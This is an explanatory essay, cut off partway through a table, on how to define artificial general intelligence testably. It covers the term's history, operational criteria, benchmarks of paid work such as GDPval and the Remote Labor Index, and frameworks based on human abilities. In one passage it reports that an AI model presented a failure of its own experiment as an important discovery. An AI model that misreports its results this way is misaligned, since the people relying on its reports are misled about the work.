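# How to Define Artificial General Intelligence So That a Claim Can Be Tested

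## What AGI has meant and what a testable claim must state

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with about as wide a range of abilities as a person, unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess. People disagree about a more exact definition. Some define AGI by the paid work a system could take over, some by the human mental abilities it matches, and others by how efficiently it learns something new. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The science journalist George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), when the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that AGI had arrived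 with the model GPT-6 Astra, neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud was writing about arms races, and feared that self-replicating factories, or military production run entirely by AI, would make a standoff between equal powers unstable. His definition fits that worry. It covers systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that can acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace people at running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle, but did not have to be conscious or copy the brain. *Measuring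 Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes Gubrud's sentence without the words "industrial or military", which makes his definition sound broader than it was.

The term did not spread from Gubrud's paper. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates the suggestion to "2002 or so"; Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, say 2001. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but the word "general" bothered him because no real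 system is good at everything.

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) describe AGI, "loosely speaking", as systems with a fair amount of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems they weren't told about when they were built. This description covers autonomy, breadth and learning but doesn't specify how much of each is required, and they concede that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term". Their opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that such a system should learn from teachers and get better at new types of problem as it meets more of them. In a later volume on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* includes the ability to generalize to fundamentally new areas.

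Later definitions kept some of these requirements and dropped others. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which the AI evaluation group METR quotes in its overview *AGI*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This keeps autonomy but drops learning. Legg has since written that by AGI he means "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, which mentions neither autonomy nor learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, complained that this departed from the standard Legg had set publicly a year before. He has a point about the shift, but going back to the original meaning would not help much, because the definitions of 1997 and 2007 already combined different sets of requirements.

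### What makes a definition operational

An operational definition specifies what to measure, how to measure it, and what result meets the definition. The idea comes from the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). The philosophy index PhilPapers describes this theory of meaning as widely rejected. One difficulty is that, under this theory, measuring length with a ruler and measuring it with a beam of light would involve two different concepts of length. But one can use operational definitions without believing that they capture a word's full meaning.

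Unemployment is a familiar example of a vague term made testable. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the previous four weeks and are available to start now. Someone who works a few hours part-time counts as employed, as does someone on vacation from a job. A person who wants a job but last looked for one five weeks ago is normally not counted as unemployed. In May 2025 these rules gave 7.2 million unemployed people in a labor force of 170.5 million, or 4.2%. The Bureau also publishes alternative measures with narrower and wider rules, and the six rates for that month ranged from 1.5% to 7.8%. None of the six is the true rate, but an economist's claim about unemployment can be checked if it names the measure used.

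AGI can be measured in several ways, but people rarely say which one they are using. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one strong claim under five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed only under the definitions based on task performance alone. It failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and the acquisition of new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute, but the differences between them are harder to dismiss because the definitions measure different things.

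### Six dimensions

The requirements that the early definitions ran together are easier to test one at a time.

Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks or abilities on which a system reaches the required standard. Depth, or performance, is how well it does on a given task, usually relative to people. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but "barely articulate". Breadth comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) has a scale that runs from a family of related tasks, such as board games, to everything human minds do.

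Learning is gaining a new skill or new knowledge from experience or instruction, and a system can have depth without it. The General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle by breaking the goal into smaller and smaller subgoals, but Pennachin and Goertzel point out that it learned nothing in the process. Breadth doesn't guarantee learning either. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, treats a large but fixed repertoire as weak evidence of adaptability. A definition also has to specify what counts as learning. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) asks whether a language model learns when it picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt and loses it when the conversation ends, and warns that sufficiently broad training can be mistaken for learning.

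Transfer is using what was learned on one task to do better, or learn faster, on another. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. But DeepMind trained a new copy from scratch for each game, so what the chess copy learned did not help the Go copy.

Robustness is keeping up performance across repeated attempts, reworded tasks and changed conditions. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Their argument supports a claim of transfer but doesn't establish robustness, since generative models can give what Burnell and colleagues call "wildly different results" when they attempt the same task several times. A calculator, by contrast, is perfectly consistent but has no transfer.

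Autonomy is how far a system works without human help, correction or approval. Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, could choose and carry out a series of steps without anyone approving them, but it wasn't robust, because it often got stuck repeating itself. A spell-checker is robust in that it flags the same misspelling every time, but it isn't autonomous, because it changes nothing until the writer clicks.

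### Six facts a claim must state

Someone who announces that a system is AGI has to supply six facts before anyone else can assess the announcement.

1. The operational definition. If the claimant has not fixed it in advance, no result can count against the claim, because a looser standard is always available afterward.

2. The task set, meaning both the tasks in the test and the larger population of tasks they are supposed to represent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's charter, which leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Without a task set, a high score on a few dozen coding problems can pass for competence at office work in general. Burnell and colleagues also want the test items held out, that is, kept private, since a model that met the answers in training may only be remembering them.

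3. The human percentile, which is the share of a comparison group that the system outperforms. "Human-level" has no fixed reference point, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A system could beat 90% of that sample on questions of contract law and still do worse than nearly every lawyer, so a percentile is no use unless the claimant also names the group.

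4. The tools. A model takes a test inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools, and the harness can change the result enormously. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar game-like environments, with the standard harness. With one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests it scored 99.9%. Someone who reports either number alone has left out much of the explanation for it.

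5. The costs, in money and in time, with failed attempts included. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* faults definitions based on task breadth for counting outputs and ignoring what they cost. Suppose two systems fix the same bug, one for a dollar and the other for $10,000 of computing. On a leaderboard that records only success they are equal, but no employer would treat them as equal. Speed matters in the same way: Burnell and colleagues compare a system that fixes a bug in a minute with one that needs six hours.

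6. The intervention rate, or how often a person has to correct, help or take over, per task or per hour of work. "Highly autonomous" is not a rate. If an engineer stepped in twenty times during a project, the finished project is evidence about the engineer and the system together, and a reader who does not know about the twenty interventions will credit all of it to the system.

Learning, transfer and robustness have no separate entries because they belong in the operational definition, which should specify whether the tasks must be new to the system, what it may study beforehand, and how many attempts it gets.

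### What the definition is for

Some uses of the term "AGI" need less precision than this, so the first step in writing a definition is to state its purpose.

A research target can be loose. The 2007 preface described what researchers should work on instead of another chess program, and "a variety of complex problems" was precise enough for that purpose. Burnell and colleagues are far more exact, but their framework produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses across ten mental faculties and does not need a single pass mark. A research target does need a sound aim. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) requires a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and objects that a definition modeled on human abilities is not really general, because human abilities are specialized. This objection is serious for a research program but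 would matter much less in a contract, where the parties can give a word whatever meaning they both accept.

A contract that depends on AGI needs a trigger that both sides will interpret the same way years later. One definition METR lists is $100 billion in profits, which the press reported as an arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Accountants can check whether a company has reached that figure, but it is a very poor measure of intelligence, because a company could earn that much from one very narrow product or fail to earn it with a very general one.

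A law binds people who never agreed to its wording, so it has to specify who certifies that a system has met the threshold for AGI and who may change that threshold later. Aguilera Briones compares an AI company's own definition of AGI to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which the public has reason to distrust even though its content may be fine. Legal thresholds also give companies an incentive to build systems that stop just short of them, while research targets do not.

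A forecast needs a date and wording clear enough that strangers would agree on whether it came true, and small changes in wording can move the date a long way. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Aguilera Briones cites, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the full automation of labor, the chance did not reach 50% until 2116. Both forecasts predate the progress of the past three years and are now poor guides to the future, but they differ by 69 years even though they came from the same survey and most readers would take the two phrases to mean nearly the same thing.

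## Choosing a standard based on paid work

A standard based on paid work compares an AI system with the people who now do the same work for a living. The best-known version, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The software developer Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI has kept that wording since at least March 2019. The definition describes an aim well enough, but anyone testing a system against it has to decide how to interpret almost every word.

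### What the Charter's wording leaves open

"Highly autonomous" needs a maximum rate of human intervention and a rule about which interventions count. A freelance designer who asks the client questions and makes revisions is generally still considered autonomous. The rule should also distinguish approving a payment from correcting a calculation.

The Charter uses the plural "systems" and does not require one system to do all the work. Several thousand narrow programs, such as one that translates and one that reads X-rays, could together outperform people at most jobs without any of them being general. To require breadth, the definition would have to say that a single system does all the tasks.

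"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. If a system writes a slightly worse contract than a lawyer, but in one minute and for one dollar, some clients will prefer it and others won't. Taken literally, the word also excludes ties, but a company that could get equally good work from an AI for less money would hardly mind that the work was no better.

A definition that compares AI with "humans" has to specify which humans, and for paid work the sensible choice is people who do that job. It also has to specify whether they are new recruits or have twenty years' experience.

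"Economically valuable work" probably means work that someone pays for. This reading includes nursing, farming and plumbing, but not raising one's own children or cooking dinner at home. People who apply the definition to language models often drop the physical jobs without saying so. The business school professor Mollick (2026) drops them openly in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. His standard is an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. He notes that this excludes most actual jobs, because computer use is only one part of them. By this standard, he judged Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to be "almost" AGI. The same model would be much further from AGI if the standard included jobs such as nursing and plumbing.

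"Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear half of what. Suppose a small town has 100 kinds of paid task, and an AI system outperforms the local workers at all the paperwork and nothing else.

| Work | Kinds of task | Hours a week | Hourly pay | Weekly wages | Does the AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 60 | 300 | $30 | $9,000 | Yes |
| Care and building work | 30 | 500 | $24 | $12,000 | No |
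| Management and legal advice | 10 | 200 | $60 | $12,000 | No |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | | $33,000 | |

The AI outperforms people at 60% of the tasks, so it meets the Charter's definition by number of tasks. But those tasks account for only 30% of the hours people work and 27% of the wages they earn. If the town council leaves out care and building work because no chatbot could do it, the AI's share rises to 86% of tasks, 60% of hours and 43% of wages. The AI then meets the definition by hours as well as by tasks, though still not by wages, without having improved.

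The number of tasks is the least reliable of these measures because it depends on how finely someone divides the work. If the council listed 80 kinds of care and building task instead of 30, the AI's share of tasks would drop from 60% to 40%, while its share of hours and wages would stay the same. But a successful AI changes wages. If competition from the AI pushed the pay for paperwork down to $10 an hour, paperwork would account for only 11% of the town's wages, and the AI would look less important as a result of its own success. A definition can prevent this by using the hours and wages of a fixed year, such as 2025, much as a price index uses a fixed basket of goods. Wages then fit the phrase "economically valuable" best, while hours are better for someone who mainly wants to know how many people's work is at stake.

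### How OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make the term binding

These gaps did little harm while the Charter was only a mission statement, but they became a commercial problem once a contract depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the clause whose history Willison traces, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies therefore needed a more concrete definition than the Charter's.

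An unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly contained a financial test for AGI. The Information, a technology news site, described the test in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This threshold came from a limit on investors' returns and was unrelated to how capable a system would have to be. The test was also hard to check, because the reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate profits, and judging that requires a forecast of future sales and costs.

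Even profits already earned would be a poor measure of capability, because they depend on competition as well as on the product. Suppose only one company has an AI that can do a certain task, and it charges $10 for each use, which costs it $1. Then a rival releases an equally good system, and the price falls to $1.10. To make $100 billion in profit, the company would have had to do the task about 11 billion times at the old price, but would have to do it a trillion times at the new one, although its AI is exactly as good as before. Profits also fall when a company spends heavily on developing its next model, and they can rise because customers find it too much trouble to switch to another supplier.

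In October 2025 the companies changed the process so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). This was an improvement, since OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of its own claim. But the announcement did not include the criteria the panel would use, and experts without an agreed test can disagree as much as the companies that appoint them.

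The same agreement also reduced the contractual consequences of reaching AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Some terms still depended on the panel. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first, and the companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service also lasted until AGI. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

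Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of what was left. Under the terms of April 27, 2026, Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. Calendar dates and a cap on payments had replaced the definition. This is probably better for a contract, because the companies don't need a panel to determine whether a date has passed.

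### Testing AI on paid work

Researchers who want to know what AI can do have to test it on the work itself. OpenAI's attempt, GDPval, starts from the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Its designers chose 44 occupations from these industries in which people do much of their work on a computer, and teams of experts wrote 30 tasks for each, 1,320 in all. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of them. In one, the AI is an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price list. In another, it works for a government agency and answers an email about a retirement savings plan. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or call it a tie.

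By February 2026 the best score was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. That version "outperforms humans at most" of these tasks only if ties count, which raises its score from exactly half to 71%. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties because some tasks leave little room to improve on a good professional's work. That is sensible for measuring usefulness, but it isn't quite what the Charter requires.

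Better models have come out since then, but many of the newer GDPval numbers measure something different. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models with one another to produce Elo ratings, the system used in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on the second version. The original GDPval-AA didn't include any human work, so its ratings couldn't show whether a model had beaten the professionals.

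The Remote Labor Index, or RLI, uses work that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected past projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept 240 after removing incomplete and unsuitable ones. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the client's brief and accompanying files and has to deliver finished work. One project is to redesign an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another is to animate a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company. Three trained evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

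When the index came out in October 2025, the best automation rate was 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Failures were often basic. About 46% of the failed projects looked amateurish, and about 36% were incomplete, for instance because a video stopped too early. Some files were corrupt or empty, and sometimes a house's design changed from one view to the next.

The rate then rose quickly. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some reports put the figure at 16.1% because the evaluators had scored only 218 of the projects when the US government restricted access to the model, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains. Even if the model had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%, still the highest at the time. In November, Claude Fable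 5.2 scored 41.3%, roughly double the 21.3% of Claude Opus 5.5 and the 20.8% of GPT-6 Astra. These numbers come from Anthropic's published comparison, as cited in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). In 13 months, the best result had risen from one project in forty to two in five. That is still short of "most", but anyone relying on a score from last summer will badly underestimate current systems.

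Some of the rise in the score between 2025 and July 2026 came from changes in the test conditions rather than from better models. Early agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized drafts until the work was good enough or the budget ran out. The newer setup is closer to how people use these systems, so it is a fairer test of what they can do.

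Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then used it on two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and people passed 8.3%. With the automated figure, Opus 4.8 would have appeared to beat Fable 5, which people later passed 15.8% of the time, about twice their rate for Opus 4.8. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could still show which of two systems was better. But a test for AGI has to show whether a system has crossed a threshold, and the judge could not do that.

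The Center's explanation is that judging these projects takes the same skills as doing them. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around inside it, and AI systems were still bad at using 3D software. If the Center is right, automated judges may improve along with the systems they grade, but someone would have to compare their judgments with people's again for each new generation. The problem is milder on office work. OpenAI found that its automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

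GDPval and the RLI can produce very different results for the same model. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval's tasks but only 2.5% of the RLI's projects, although the reasoning settings differed. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which usually produce text or office documents. The RLI leans heavily toward design, video and 3D models, partly because evaluators had to be able to inspect the work on a screen. Its projects also take people about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, but length alone doesn't seem to make them hard, since the models in the July results did no worse on the longer projects than on the shorter ones. In early 2026, people could have used real data on paid work either to support a claim of AGI, by citing GDPval, or to dispute it, by citing the RLI.

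Neither test weights its tasks by their importance in the economy. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, whether it employs millions of people or a few thousand. The RLI's mix reflects what freelancers offered and what evaluators could judge. Scale Labs also publishes the total price of the projects an AI completed successfully. This measure comes closer to "economically valuable" than a simple count, but it covers only about $144,000 worth of work.

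The research group Epoch AI tested AI more directly, on its own employees' work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his tasks over to AI, and it failed all of them. By October his colleagues had built a larger test, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each got about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

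Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead. On average they met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this score as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Even a single missed requirement can do a lot of damage. In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. An employer would have to find that error before using anything else in the report. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

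Epoch would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. This standard is demanding, since many human first drafts also come back with comments, and the models had no chance to respond to any. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard. Two of the six held the top places on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines the results of many other tests. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests before release, Fable 5.2 and its less restricted counterpart solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. So a model can do work that very few people could do and still not be ready for an ordinary office job.

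Eleven tasks at one research organization can't represent the whole economy. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks is sensible if the purpose is to find out what AI still can't do. But if a definition of AGI requires AI to pass most of the tasks on a list, the list has to stay the same once testing begins, because no system could ever meet the definition if each task were deleted when AI learned to do it.

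### Arguments for and against the standard

The best reason to define AGI by paid work is that workers, employers and governments want to know whether AI can do people's jobs. They care much less whether it has a humanlike memory or learns the way a child does. A work-based standard allows a system to succeed by any method. It also comes with a measure of success, because clients and employers already decide whether work is good enough to pay for. The clearest example is Epoch's chart-making task, where a model met the standard and Epoch started using it for that job.

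But the tests cover only part of what workers do. In all of them the AI gets a set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result. A designer also talks to clients to find out what they want, which often differs from what they asked for, and deals with their complaints afterward. The RLI excludes any project that involves working directly with clients, so it has no tutoring or customer service. It also leaves out work whose effects take a long time to show, such as raising a website's search ranking. GDPval gives the AI everything it needs that it can't find on the web, whereas an office worker has to know which old files matter. A test called APEX-Agents, on banking, consulting and legal work, adds irrelevant files for this reason, and in February 2026 the best model passed only 30% of its tasks.

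Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even systems with near-perfect scores on these tests would change jobs more than eliminate them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, delegating them and checking the results, as programmers already do. If they are right, a system could outperform professionals on every task in GDPval without being able to hold any of the 44 jobs. The Charter refers to "work", which includes planning and checking as well as carrying out tasks.

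Physical work is a larger omission. GDPval selects occupations that people do largely on computers, and the RLI excludes physical labor altogether. These limits make the tests practical to run, and a score is good evidence about remote work. But it can't support a claim about most work unless someone also tests the system on cleaning, cooking, construction and care.

Waiting until AI has actually taken over most jobs, instead of testing it, would bring in factors that have nothing to do with the system. If the law requires a licensed pharmacist to approve every prescription, an AI that is better than any pharmacist will replace none of them. When the US government restricted access to Fable 5, customers who lost the model could no longer use it to replace a freelancer, although its capabilities had not changed. If AI made illustrations ten times cheaper and customers ordered twenty times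 as many, the people who check and correct them might end up with more work than before. Answers to surveys about when AI will have automated all jobs, instead of when it will be able to do them, depend partly on these factors.

The disagreement over GDPval shows why it is hard to do without either kind of evidence. Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that models had matched industry experts on it soon after its release, while AI's effect on the economy remained muted, and concluded that the benchmark was missing something. Another explanation, from Hong and colleagues, is that work that is 65% right still needs a person to find and fix the rest, so most of the economic benefit arrives only when AI gets a whole task right. Their own chart-making example supports this, though an organization that studies AI will probably adopt it faster than a hospital or a law firm. Companies may also be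 slow to adopt AI that is already good enough for many tasks. A forecast about jobs would have to account for slow adoption, but a definition of AGI should not, because it concerns what the system can do.

For someone who wants to keep the spirit of the Charter, a more testable version might read as follows:

> A single AI system meets this definition if its finished work is at least as good as an experienced professional's on tasks that made up more than half of all paid working hours in the United States in 2025, with no human help after the initial instructions.

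This wording counts ties, includes physical work and fixes the year. Testing it still requires a list of tasks, drawn from all occupations in proportion to the hours people spend on them, and human judges to compare the results. No existing test comes close to that. An expanded version of the RLI could come closer if the wording said "all paid hours of remote work" instead of "all paid working hours", but that would define something narrower than the Charter's AGI.

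## Choosing a standard based on human abilities

A standard based on human abilities compares an AI system with what people's minds can do, whether or not anyone would pay for those abilities. Remembering yesterday's conversation, following the plot of a film and folding a shape in one's head all count. Researchers have made three main attempts to make this standard measurable. Google DeepMind published one in 2023 and another in 2026, and 33 researchers from universities, companies and safety organizations published theirs in 2025. The three differ on how good a system has to be and on whether a workaround can stand in for a missing ability.

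### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, started from nine existing ideas of AGI. These included Gubrud's definition, the OpenAI Charter's, and the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person chatting with it by text can't tell it from a human. From the strengths and faults of the nine they drew six principles for a good definition:

1. It should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. This leaves out consciousness, which nobody has an agreed way to detect in a machine, and any resemblance to the brain.
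2. It should cover both breadth and depth. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had called the language models of 2023 AGI because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues reply that a model which can write code but often gets it wrong is not yet good enough.
3. It should require mental tasks but not physical ones. The mental tasks include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or realizing when to ask for help.
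4. It should require the ability to do a task, not actual use in the world, since laws and customs can keep a capable system out of a job.
5. The test tasks should resemble things people value doing in real life, even if a computer can't easily grade them.
6. It should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finish line, as the car industry's levels of driving automation do.

The stages are levels of performance, each with a narrow and a general version. The examples below come from the paper.

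| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
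| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None in 2023 |

"Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English. A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most mental tasks. A Competent AGI could therefore be superhuman at chess and very bad at writing limericks. Older texts call Level 4 "Virtuoso", but the levels are otherwise the same.

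In September 2023, Morris and colleagues classified ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI". The chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were worse at mathematics and factual accuracy. That classification is now out of date. This year, an Anthropic model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which puts it above the level of an unskilled person in mathematics.

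The levels are useful for translating between definitions. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree about a system's level but use "AGI" to mean different levels. According to the paper, Legg's "cognitive tasks that people can typically do" corresponds roughly to Competent AGI, while the OpenAI Charter's definition is closer to Exceptional AGI. The match with the Charter is debatable, because a system better than 60% of accountants outperforms most accountants but would only be at the Competent level.

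The framework is incomplete as a test. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks that make up "most mental tasks" or set a pass mark. They expect the mark to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent even though each of them fails at some things. They would rule that a system is not an AGI at a given level if testers could find tasks that people typically manage and it doesn't. To qualify, a system would have to pass most of a large benchmark to which testers kept adding new tasks. Until someone builds that benchmark, two careful people can assign the same system to different levels.

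The framework has a separate scale for autonomy, because people may let a system do less than it can. The scale runs from no AI at all, through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, to AI as an agent that works entirely on its own. Greater ability makes the higher settings possible, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a hospital could use an Expert AGI only as a consultant that gives an opinion when a doctor requests one. This system would still be an AGI by the framework's levels of ability, but it might not be one under the Charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems".

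The division into narrow and general has drawn criticism too. With only two columns, Siri sits beside AlphaGo, although Siri could at least set a timer and answer a question about the weather. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone trying to predict a system's effects needs to know how general it is. They propose five grades above zero:

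- Single speciality: one task, such as one game, with no transfer even to closely related tasks.
- Task domain mastery: a family of similar tasks, such as board games.
- Multiple task domain mastery: several areas that draw on different abilities, for instance language, logic and creative work.
- Majority task domain mastery: most areas of human mental work.
- Fully general: all of them.

This is a fair objection to the table, but less so to the thinking behind it, since Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks. The grades help most with systems that are neither narrow nor fully general, such as one that handles both contracts and illustrations. Someone using them would still have to decide what counts as a majority and, because "mastery" has no percentile attached, borrow a level of performance from elsewhere, such as the 50th percentile of skilled adults.

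### A score out of 100

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have, and AI researchers can use their list instead of inventing one. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues take this approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), defining AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They deliberately exclude economic value.

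Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Researchers give many tests to many people, then use a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes the theory as having three layers. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and processing speed are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which unrelated words were paired, are at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

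Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains and gave each one 10% of the total, so that no favorite subject would dominate. A system with 100% is an AGI. In October 2025 they published these scores, in points out of ten:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
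| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
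| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
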